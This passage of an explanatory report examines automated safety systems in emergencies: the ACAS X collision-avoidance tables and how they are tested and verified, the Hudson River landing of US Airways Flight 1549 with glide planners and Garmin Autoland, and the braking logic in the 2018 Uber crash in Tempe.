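Safety also improved. The standard measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 1.48% for ACAS X and 3.60% for TCAS II. For every 1,000 near-collisions without a system, there would be about 15 with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS II. Both figures include near-collisions that the systems cause by moving aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other, which make up more than half of the ACAS X total.

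A cost function penalizes only the behavior it describes, so a table computed from it can avoid a penalty without behaving as the designers intended. In the early version that von Essen and Giannakopoulou rebuilt, the system advised a climb for two seconds, withdrew the advice and then, a second later, advised a descent. They suggest this may have happened because stopping and starting again carried a smaller penalty than a direct reversal, though the two would seem much the same to a pilot.

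The table also gave no advice when two aircraft at nearly the same height were about to pass, presumably because an alert so late would have added a penalty with little chance of helping. A crew, however, might take the silence to mean that they were safe. The probability of reaching such a situation was at most 0.3% from any starting position 40 seconds earlier.

### Simulated encounters

Random simulation shows how often a system fails, provided the simulated traffic and pilots are realistic. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, reports 1.5 million simulated encounters in which both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system. The risk ratio was 0.28% with ACAS X and 0.8% with TCAS II, and ACAS X also issued fewer alerts.

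But these studies usually assumed standard pilot responses and adjusted the results afterwards for errors in measured altitude. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, included the errors in the simulation, where they could change which advisories the system issued. In encounters with horizontal turns, this raised the estimated probability of a near-collision by 63% for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and by only 5.6% for TCAS II. Stroeve suggests that the developers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simulations they used to evaluate it. Before the errors were included, ACAS Xa had a considerably lower estimated risk than TCAS II in these encounters, so the result is a reason to test ACAS Xa differently rather than to prefer TCAS II.

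Variation in how pilots responded mattered much more than the choice between the two systems. In one of Stroeve's examples, a crew that ignored ACAS Xa passed 450 feet vertically from the other aircraft, while a crew that obeyed slowly had a near-collision. By the time the slow crew began to level off, the system had reversed the other aircraft's instruction, and it then reversed the slow crew's instruction too. In von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model, the chance of a near-collision from the worst starting position was about 7 in 10,000, but only 2 in 100 million if the pilot always reacted at once.

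### Searching for likely failures

Failures are so rare that random simulation produces few to study. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to search for them. A search program chooses the simulator's random numbers, which determine what the aircraft do each second. The program receives a higher score for more probable events and a large penalty if there is no near-collision. This penalty shrinks as the aircraft get closer. The program tries many continuations of an encounter and concentrates on the most promising ones, using a method also used in computer Go.

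The search found near-collisions in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters and 25% of the three-aircraft encounters. The program was steering the aircraft towards near-collisions, so these percentages are not failure rates. Most of the near-collisions happened only when several things went wrong together. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the 5 seconds before a pilot responded, so he began his climb from below the other aircraft and had too little time to reverse. Others involved sharp turns, or pilots who were already moving the wrong way when the advisory came.

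With three aircraft, the search found a coordination fault. The computers exchange messages in pairs, so an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level while the others go above and below it. But in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and were then told to fly at the same vertical speed, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, but the search found it without any information about how the software worked.

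### Proving when the table is safe

Neither kind of simulation can show that a failure is impossible. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead proved which advisories are safe in which positions.

Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The slowest climb that complies accelerates upward at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches that rate, then follows a straight line. An intruder that stays more than 100 feet below this path, or more than 500 feet away horizontally, cannot come too close, because climbing faster only increases the vertical gap. The researchers turned this reasoning into a formula for each type of advisory and proved the formulas correct with KeYmaera, a program for checking proofs. They then compared the formulas with the advice at 648,591,384,375 points in the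 ACAS X table.

With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 97.7% of the points were either safe or could not have been made safe by any available advisory. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been provably safe. In one case, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If the pilot kept climbing at that rate, the aircraft would be about 1,000 feet above the intruder when they passed 22 seconds later. The table's advisory was not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once, the intruder descends to within 67 feet of the aircraft's altitude as they meet. The developers traced the fault largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began improving them.

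The proof assumes that measurements are accurate, that the intruder keeps a constant speed and direction, and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. It also requires each advisory to be safe if the pilot follows it indefinitely, although ACAS X would often correct the advisory in time. Many of the 15 billion points may therefore be harmless in practice. The comparison also left out situations between the table's points, where the system interpolates and the best advice can differ from the advice at every surrounding point.

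### Whether anyone can read the table

Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that an engineer might not be able to understand the computed logic directly, so the safety community would need confidence in the method that produced it. Engineers can trace a TCAS II advisory back to a rule, but they lose that ability with ACAS X because its advisories come from comparing numbers that each summarize a huge range of possible futures.

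In practice, the 744 pages of interacting rules are also hard to read, and only a few people understand them. The assumptions behind ACAS X are much shorter. Engineers can question whether pilots have a one-in-six chance of responding each second, or whether a near-collision should count as much as 100 alerts. Rosenkrans reports that Castle compared adjusting the models and penalties to turning the knobs on a radio. Engineers can also plot parts of the table to see where it advises a climb or a descent, and Holland and colleagues used such plots to improve it.

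Even a person who knows the costs cannot predict how the table will behave. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou kept the costs the same and computed a table with smaller steps between entries. They expected it to be safer, but it produced significantly more near-collisions and fewer alerts. Its total cost was lower because the extra detail allowed it to issue fewer alerts. Engineers therefore have to check the behaviour that the costs produce, and may need to set the costs again whenever the table's design changes.

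Access to the assumptions is also limited. According to Stroeve, the published standard for ACAS Xa has 489 pages of algorithms, and the standards body RTCA distributes the 80 megabytes of tables separately. The standard omits the decision model and cost function used to compute the tables. The argument that people can examine the assumptions therefore holds for the developers, but outsiders can examine only the resulting tables.

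### ACAS X in service

US and European regulators now permit airliners to use ACAS X, as FlightGlobal reported in January 2026. According to an article republished by the International Federation of Airworthiness, bringing the system into US airspace took 15 years of research, standard-setting and testing. Pilots see the same kinds of instruction on the same displays as before, so they need little new training.

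Among the versions for other aircraft, ACAS Xu, for drones, also advises turns and gives earlier guidance on keeping a safe distance. Stroeve simulated a remote pilot who followed this guidance strictly but steered back towards the planned route whenever it allowed. When two drones at the same speed converged at 45 degrees, the drone following the guidance kept turning away and back without getting past the other. In another run it was faster and got past after flying an extra 10.6 km. In these encounters, the drone had to complete its journey as well as avoid a collision.

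ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, has attracted attention since January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington and 67 people died. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype on the helicopter alerted its crew to the jet 73 seconds before the collision. On the jet, neither TCAS II nor ACAS Xa would have issued an instruction to climb or descend, because both suppress such instructions at low altitude.

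A bill described in March by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would require aircraft that must now carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa, and would require a study of whether the systems could issue alerts and instructions at lower altitudes. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, objects that the bill does not fully carry out the agency's recommendations. Lampert reports in *Les compagnies aériennes américaines étudient un système de sécurité* that Congress was still considering two bills on collision-avoidance equipment in September.

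## Landing after an in-flight emergency: US Airways Flight 1549 and automatic landing

An aircraft can continue flying after it avoids a mountain or another aircraft, but if it loses its engines it has to come down, and someone has to choose where. On 15 January 2009, after Canada geese wrecked both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 flying over New York, the pilots chose the Hudson River. They landed on it, and all 155 people on board survived. The cockpit transcript in the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gives the time of each remark, which helps to separate what the pilots did from memory, what they read from a checklist and what they judged for themselves.

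### Three and a half minutes

The aircraft hit the birds about 2,800 feet above the ground and 4.5 miles from LaGuardia, the airport it had just left.

| Seconds after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, turns on the engine ignition |
| 10 | He starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that drives a spare generator |
| 12 | He takes the controls from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles |
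| 17 | He asks for the checklist for loss of thrust on both engines |
| 22 | He radios that they are turning back towards LaGuardia |
| 39 | Skiles starts reading the checklist aloud |
| 59 | Sullenberger turns down a LaGuardia runway and says they may end up in the Hudson |
| 99 | He asks about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
| 120 | He tells the passengers to brace |
| 134 | He rules out Teterboro |
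| 154 | He calls for the flaps |
| 212 | The aircraft touches the water |

Sullenberger's first three actions come closest to a trained reflex. He took them within 12 seconds, before anyone had opened the checklist, and later told investigators that he had done the ignition step from memory. Skiles had qualified on the A320 only two weeks earlier, and with the training fresh in his mind, he knew where to find the right checklist and had it out by the time Sullenberger asked for it.

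The pilots could not use a checklist to determine which runway was within reach. Sullenberger later said that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he fell short he would have nowhere else to land. Before committing to any runway, he wanted to be sure he could line up with it, touch down neither short nor long, stay on it and descend gently enough to keep the landing gear from collapsing. The river was the only other place he considered long, wide and smooth enough to land on.

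### A checklist written for 20,000 feet

Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude. The checklist gives a descent rate of about 1,600 feet per minute for a glide without engines. At that rate, an A320 can glide for more than 12 minutes from 20,000 feet but less than two minutes from 3,000. Flight 1549 stayed in the air somewhat longer than that, probably because the left engine still produced a little thrust.

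The checklist was three pages long, and the crew completed about a third of it. One early item required 300 knots, the best speed for restarting the engines in the airflow, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. Other items required the pilots to switch the engines off, wait 30 seconds and switch them on again. Skiles spent 30 to 40 seconds on these attempts. They could not have worked because the engines were still burning fuel and had internal damage that no pilot could fix, but the cockpit instruments could not show him this.

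Starting the auxiliary power unit was the eleventh item on the checklist, after at least a minute of waiting. The crew stopped at the ninth, so they would not have reached it by following the list in order. The NTSB concluded that Sullenberger's early start of the unit improved the outcome because it guaranteed electrical power and kept the computers' stall protection working. Recorded engine speeds suggest that the engines could not have supplied this power after Skiles switched the left one off to restart it. Its core slowed from 83% of full speed to 39%, below the roughly 54% its generator needed, and the right engine was already turning too slowly to help.

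The pilots' training had the same gap. In the simulator, US Airways started the double engine failure at 25,000 feet and always let the crew restart one engine, so pilots never had to land without power. The other A320 operators that investigators contacted did not practise the failure at low altitude either.

The NTSB recommended a separate low-altitude checklist and guidelines for emergency checklists that considered "gates", such as an instruction to skip to a later step if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. In programming, this is a conditional jump. It would have taken Flight 1549's crew past the restart attempts, but somebody first had to think of a double engine failure at that height, and that happened only after the accident.

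### What the simulator trials show

In April 2009 investigators and pilots tried to repeat the flight in Airbus simulators in Toulouse. In 15 usable runs, the pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed:

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

These pilots knew in advance what would happen and where they were going. A real crew needs time to understand the failure and decide what to do, so the investigators also tried a return to LaGuardia's runway 13 after a 35-second delay, but that attempt failed.

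A single failed run does not prove that a return after 35 seconds was impossible, since a different pilot might have managed it. The immediate turns are more informative. Even with perfect foreknowledge, pilots missed the runway almost half the time, and a real aircraft that fell short of LaGuardia would have crashed in a crowded city. Even without counting people on the ground, if a failed return would have killed everyone on board, ditching was the better choice as long as it offered more than about a 53% chance of survival. With a realistic delay, that threshold would have been lower. The NTSB concluded that the river gave the best chance of survival.

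The good outcome doesn't prove that ditching was safe. Airbus obtained its ditching approval by assuming the aircraft would meet the water at a shallow descent angle of about half a degree. In 12 simulated ditchings, only an Airbus test pilot using a special technique came in that shallow. Flight 1549 came down at 3.4 degrees, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage. The passengers were also lucky that it was daylight, that the aircraft carried rafts the flight did not require, and that the first ferry reached them within about three minutes.

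### What the flight-control computers did

On an A320, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls and loses lift if this angle becomes too large. The pilot cannot exceed the limit even by pulling the stick all the way back.

Sullenberger was flying slowly enough to activate this protection for the last 150 feet of the descent. In the last 50 feet, he pulled the stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the landing, but the computers weakened his command. The aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5, while descending at 12.5 feet per second.

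The protection therefore let a busy pilot pull back as hard as he could without risk of stalling, but it also withheld some of the lift he was asking for. The system worked as Airbus had designed it, so the NTSB did not call this a malfunction but wanted pilots to learn about it in training. Without the limit, Sullenberger might have landed more softly or stalled just above the river.

The low speed came from human error under pressure. Sullenberger later misremembered it, telling investigators that he had kept to the best gliding speed until he lowered the flaps and then stayed safely above the minimum. The flight recorder shows that he was at or slightly below the minimum for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below it over the last 200 feet.

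A spoken low-speed warning might have helped, but Airbus had given ground-proximity warnings priority over it. These sounded repeatedly during the descent and ended with a series of "pull up" commands, which the aircraft had no thrust to follow. A separate ditching checklist included a step to switch the ground warnings off, but Airbus left that step out when it copied the ditching procedure into the engine-failure checklist.

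### Did the pilots use a rule about the windscreen?

According to a popular account, the pilots used a simple visual rule to judge which runways they could reach. In the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's version, described on the decision-making website Farnam Street, the pilot looks at the airport's control tower, and if it rises in the windscreen, the aircraft will not reach the airport. The rule is related to the gaze rule for catching a ball, which *A Simple Heuristic Successfully Used by Humans, Animals, and Machines* (Gigerenzer and Gray, 2017) presents as an alternative to complicated calculation.

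The geometry is sound because, in a steady, straight glide, the point where the aircraft will reach the ground stays at the same angle below the horizon, while points beyond it appear to rise and nearer points appear to sink. An A320 without thrust travels about 17 feet forward for each foot it descends, so it can glide about 8.4 nautical miles from 3,000 feet. From that height, an airfield 10 nautical miles ahead appears to rise from 2.8 degrees below the horizon to 2.3 degrees below it by the halfway point. An airfield 5 nautical miles ahead appears to sink from 5.6 degrees to 7.9 degrees below the horizon by the halfway point.

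At long range, though, the movement is very slow. In 10 seconds at 200 knots, an airfield 10 miles away rises by only 0.03 degrees, less than a tenth of the width of the full moon. No pilot could see that through the windscreen of a shaking aircraft. A pilot could more easily use a different rule, which is to judge how far the airfield is below the horizon and compare that angle with the glide angle of a little over 3 degrees.

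The rule also requires the aircraft to be flying towards the airport. Forty seconds after Sullenberger saw the birds, Flight 1549 was heading north-west, and LaGuardia was behind its left wing. The rule could not have applied to LaGuardia until the aircraft had completed most of the turn back, and that turn would have used up much of its remaining height.

The main evidence for the story is a remark by Skiles that the judgement is "not so much a mathematical calculation as visual", followed by a description of points rising and descending in the windscreen. He was describing what pilots see in general, and he was reading the checklist while Sullenberger decided where to land. A columnist in The Spectator gives a similar account of how Sullenberger ruled out Teterboro, but introduces it with "I think". Sullenberger told investigators that Teterboro was too far away for their height and speed,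 and Skiles told them that it did not look viable. The pilots very probably judged by eye, but there is little evidence that they used this particular rule. A pilot who knows the windscreen rule could offer it afterwards as a plausible explanation without having used it.

### Computing which runways are in reach

A computer can work out the range directly. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017), in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies*, describe a planner that does the following:

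1. It starts with the aircraft's glide ratio, the distance it travels forward for each foot of height lost. For an A320 this is 17.25 in a straight glide. In a turn, the planner multiplies it by the cosine of the bank angle.
2. For each runway, it draws the shortest route made up of a turn, a straight line and another turn. It tries bank angles of 20, 30 and 45 degrees.
3. It calculates the height at the end of the route. If the aircraft would arrive below the runway, the planner rejects the route. If it would arrive too high, the planner adds spirals or a longer final approach.
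4. It ranks the remaining routes by averaging six scores, which favour, for example, staying high, staying close to the runway and avoiding steep turns near the ground.
5. During the flight, it measures the real glide ratio from airspeed and altitude and plans again. In this way it can take account of wind, damage or an engine that still gives some thrust.

Steeper turns lose height faster but finish sooner, so they lose less height overall. At 225 knots, an aircraft loses about 2,400 feet in a half-circle at 20 degrees of bank, 1,600 feet at 30 degrees and 1,200 feet at 45. At 3,000 feet, this difference determines whether it can turn back.

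Paul and colleagues ran the planner on positions from Flight 1549's recorder at four-second intervals, counting from Sullenberger's call of "birds" a second before the strike. It found routes to two LaGuardia runways for the first 24 seconds, to one of them at 28 seconds, and to none at 32 seconds. With a more favourable glide ratio of 19, taken from a flight simulator, it still found a route at 36 seconds.

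By either figure, LaGuardia was out of reach when Sullenberger rejected it at 59 seconds. A crew with such a planner might have made it back if they had trusted it at once. But the later routes required 45-degree turns close to the ground, and the calculation assumed a gliding speed of 225 knots, which the aircraft did not reach after the strike. Nobody had to fly the successful routes either, and in the NTSB's trials, pilots who turned immediately still failed seven times in 15.

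The planner would have measured the glide ratio too late to help much. It needs about 10 seconds of steady descent to do so, and Flight 1549 kept climbing for at least 16 seconds after the call. The first measurement would have arrived at least 26 seconds after the call, when the last runway was about to become unreachable. Until then, the planner would have needed a preset ratio, and the difference between 17.25 and 19 moved the deadline by eight seconds.

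The planner also leaves out part of the decision Sullenberger had to make. It treats a runway as reachable even if the aircraft would arrive with no height to spare, and none of its six scores accounts for people on the ground. In the Flight 1549 test it considered only runways, so it could not have chosen the river over a runway that was barely within reach. Engineers could add the river as a landing site, but they would then have to quantify the risks of ditching and of falling short over a city. The model helicopter's autorotation landings did not involve this choice either.

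### Garmin Autoland

Garmin, which makes aircraft instruments, sells a system for small aircraft that chooses an airport and lands there. Its main purpose is to take over from a pilot who has collapsed. *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL*, from Hackaday, gives the example of Helios Airways Flight 522, an airliner that flew on under autopilot with nobody conscious on board until it ran out of fuel and crashed.

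Autoland works through a fixed sequence:

1. A passenger presses a button, or the system activates itself.
2. It takes over the controls and chooses an airport.
3. It tells air traffic controllers and nearby aircraft by radio what it is doing.
4. It descends, flies the approach and lands.
5. It brings the aircraft to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* gives the altitude as about 23,000 feet. The aircraft dated from 1984, and King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had installed Autoland only in February 2025.

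The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged by itself. They could have switched it off, but they let it continue because they did not know how serious the problem was, and watched it in case they had to take over. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed there safely. Its automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, although neither pilot was incapacitated. The aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet the next day, according to Thurber (2025), *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

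Autoland's assessment of the crew was thus wrong. By the standard of the F-16's ground-avoidance system, this might count as a nuisance activation, since the two pilots were conscious, had oxygen and could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. But an unnecessary Autoland activation is much less harmful than an unwanted pull-up in a dogfight. The pilots have minutes to switch Autoland off, whereas waiting for proof that they are unconscious could use up time and fuel. The flight was also a favourable test because two people were ready to step in. They didn't need to, so it is still good evidence that the full sequence works in an aircraft that can fly normally.

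The sequence covers an incapacitated pilot and, as in Colorado, a loss of cabin pressure that may soon incapacitate one. It needs an aircraft that still responds to its controls and a suitable runway within range. It appears not to cover a total loss of thrust, because it has no step for gliding to a landing or for landing away from an airport. Flight 1549 had two alert pilots but no usable engine. An automatic system for that emergency would need a planner like the one Paul and colleagues built, a way to recognise within seconds that the engines would not recover, and a rule for when to stop trying to reach any runway and land elsewhere.

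## The 2018 Uber collision in Tempe: a one-second delay before braking

Drivers in an emergency rarely have the three and a half minutes that the crew of Flight 1549 had. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and software, and an employee sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. According to the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away, but the software never braked hard.

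### Losing track of a pedestrian

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software either treated the reclassified object as stationary or predicted its path from an assumed goal. It always treated "other" objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

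| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
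| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | The wait ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel |

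The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her speed only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian for long enough.

Her movement was easy to predict without classifying her. She was about 3 m from the central reservation 5.6 seconds before impact, and about 6 m from it at 3.9 seconds, when she had just entered the lane next to the car's. Her speed was therefore roughly 1.8 m/s. The lanes were 4.1 m wide, so at a steady pace she would enter the car's lane 2.3 seconds later and leave it after 4.6 seconds. The car would arrive after 3.9 seconds, while she was still in its lane. The constant-bearing rule that sailors use would have given the same warning, also without classifying her.

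### What the software did in an emergency

Uber defined an emergency by how sharply the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. The limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 m/s³. If avoiding the collision required more than either, the software followed this procedure:

1. It held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During this time it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator.
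2. If the danger remained and braking within the limits would prevent the collision, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits would not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

By this definition, an emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and after another second without braking it would normally require even more. Step 2 could therefore apply only if the situation had eased during the wait, for instance because the pedestrian had stopped. Otherwise, in the most dangerous cases, the car would brake only gently.

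Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Needless braking is dangerous. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports that 25 of 32 drivers in a simulator could not override false emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

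The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system also delayed its response to avoid nuisance activations, but they timed the delay so that a full recovery would still work when it ended. Uber's system waited one second regardless of how much time was left.

### The effect of one more second of braking

When the wait began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), and the logged speeds put it about 22.3 m from the point of impact. It was already slowing at about 1.2 m/s² for a planned right turn, which is why it hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If a car brakes at a constant deceleration a over a distance d, its speed falls from v₀ to v according to

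v² = v₀² − 2ad

Real braking takes time to build up, so the jerk limit matters too. These are the approximate results of starting to brake at 1.2 seconds instead of waiting until 0.2:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None beyond the slowing for the turn, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 30 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk of 20 m/s³ | 22 mph |
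| Up to 0.92 g, the car's measured capability, with jerk of 20 m/s³ | 12 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | The car stops about 1.6 m short |

Within Uber's own limits, braking a second earlier would have reduced the impact speed by about 9 mph and the impact energy by about 40%. The jerk limit made a large difference because it meant braking would have taken almost 1.2 seconds to reach full strength. The last row is unrealistic, since no brakes reach full force instantly, but it shows that the car was close to being able to stop even that late.

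Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians and could have braked during this time, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

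Volvo later ran a counterfactual simulation, replaying the crash with its own system active and using 20 variations of Herzberg's path and walking speed. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was assessing its own product. However, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

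### The operator as the fallback

With the Volvo system off and Uber's software delaying its braking, the operator was responsible for emergency braking. Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. This operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about 6 seconds until 1 second before the impact. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

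The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. This estimate seems cautious because the investigators apparently set the latest safe moment to brake at 2.1 seconds before impact, the time a full stop takes. A braking car covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at a steady speed, so the operator could have braked later and still stopped in time. An attentive operator would therefore probably have prevented the collision, but only by reacting to the pedestrian directly. The one-second wait would have been little help because the car did not announce it, and the only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

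Researchers have measured how long people take to regain control from automation, usually after an alert. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval from a request to take over to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases from the literature, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds. Even that is longer than Uber's one-second delay, and the car would still have had to slow down after the driver responded.

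Averages also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and these drivers are the most likely to crash. The distributions in the review have a long tail of slow responses, and the studies it covers recommend allowing between 5 and 15 seconds. Drivers also may not be fully in control when they first touch the controls. In the simulator study *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle.

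The situation in Tempe was closer to a silent failure, in which the automation goes wrong without an alert. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) report in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that people in laboratory studies respond to such failures within about 1 to 2 seconds if the need to steer is urgent and obvious. Some studies found slower responses when people also had a mental task to do. These experiments were short, whereas Uber's operator had completed the same route 73 times.

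Looking at the road does not fully solve the problem. Louw, Merat and Jamson, in *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, had 16 people in a simulator avoid a stationary car that came into view when the vehicle in front changed lanes. After only one minute of automation, they began to steer later and swerved more sharply than when they had been driving themselves, even if they had watched the road throughout. Nobody crashed, but they had 6.5 seconds to avoid the car.

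Monitoring also becomes harder as the software improves. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf point out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that safety drivers who rarely need to intervene lose vigilance and come to expect false alarms. Engineers also fix the faults that drivers notice most easily, so the remaining ones tend to be harder for a person to catch.

Uber used two people per car until autumn 2017, when it removed the second person and gave the remaining operator a tablet for logging events. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

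The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, objects to this ranking. His *Death By Uber 4* argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips. "Inevitable" is too strong, because the operator chose to watch a programme against company rules. But Green is right that the design depended on sustained attention, and the NTSB itself says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

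### Slowing for something unidentified

A careful driver who sees an indistinct shape in the road usually eases off before working out what it is. The driver doesn't need to know whether it is a pedestrian or a cyclist, because either is a reason to slow down, and uncertainty is a further reason. Uber's software had no such early, mild response. The car continued at 45 mph while the software kept changing its classification of the object, and by the time it detected the danger, only hard braking could have helped.

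Braking at 2 m/s², about as firmly as for an ordinary red light, would have made a large difference. If the car had begun slowing at that rate when Herzberg entered the next lane, 3.9 seconds before the impact, it would have reached her path a second later than it did, at about 23 mph. By then she would have walked nearly 2 m farther, so the car might have missed her.

An engineer could have specified this response. A simple rule would be to slow down whenever an object on the road is moving towards the car's lane or keeps being reclassified. A more general method would be to assign a probability to each path the object might take and choose the action with the lowest expected penalty, as ACAS X does with uncertain aircraft positions. If there were even a modest chance that the object was crossing, the risk of hitting it could outweigh the small penalty for slowing gently.

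Someone would still have to decide how many needless slowdowns to accept. Streetsblog LA (2018) cites a report in The Information in which two anonymous sources at Uber said the company had made its emergency braking less sensitive to unidentified objects. It also quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who explains that more cautious software brakes unnecessarily more often, which makes the ride less comfortable. The NTSB's account does not confirm that Uber reduced the sensitivity, but the same trade-off led Uber to introduce the one-second delay.

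Uber had already explicitly identified the danger of people crossing mid-road. It trained its operators, who were the human fallback for the software, to watch for them by using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. However, Uber had not programmed the software to account for them.

### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph, it had changed much of the procedure:

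- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Uber removed the one-second wait, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even if this would only reduce the severity of a collision.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.
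- Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

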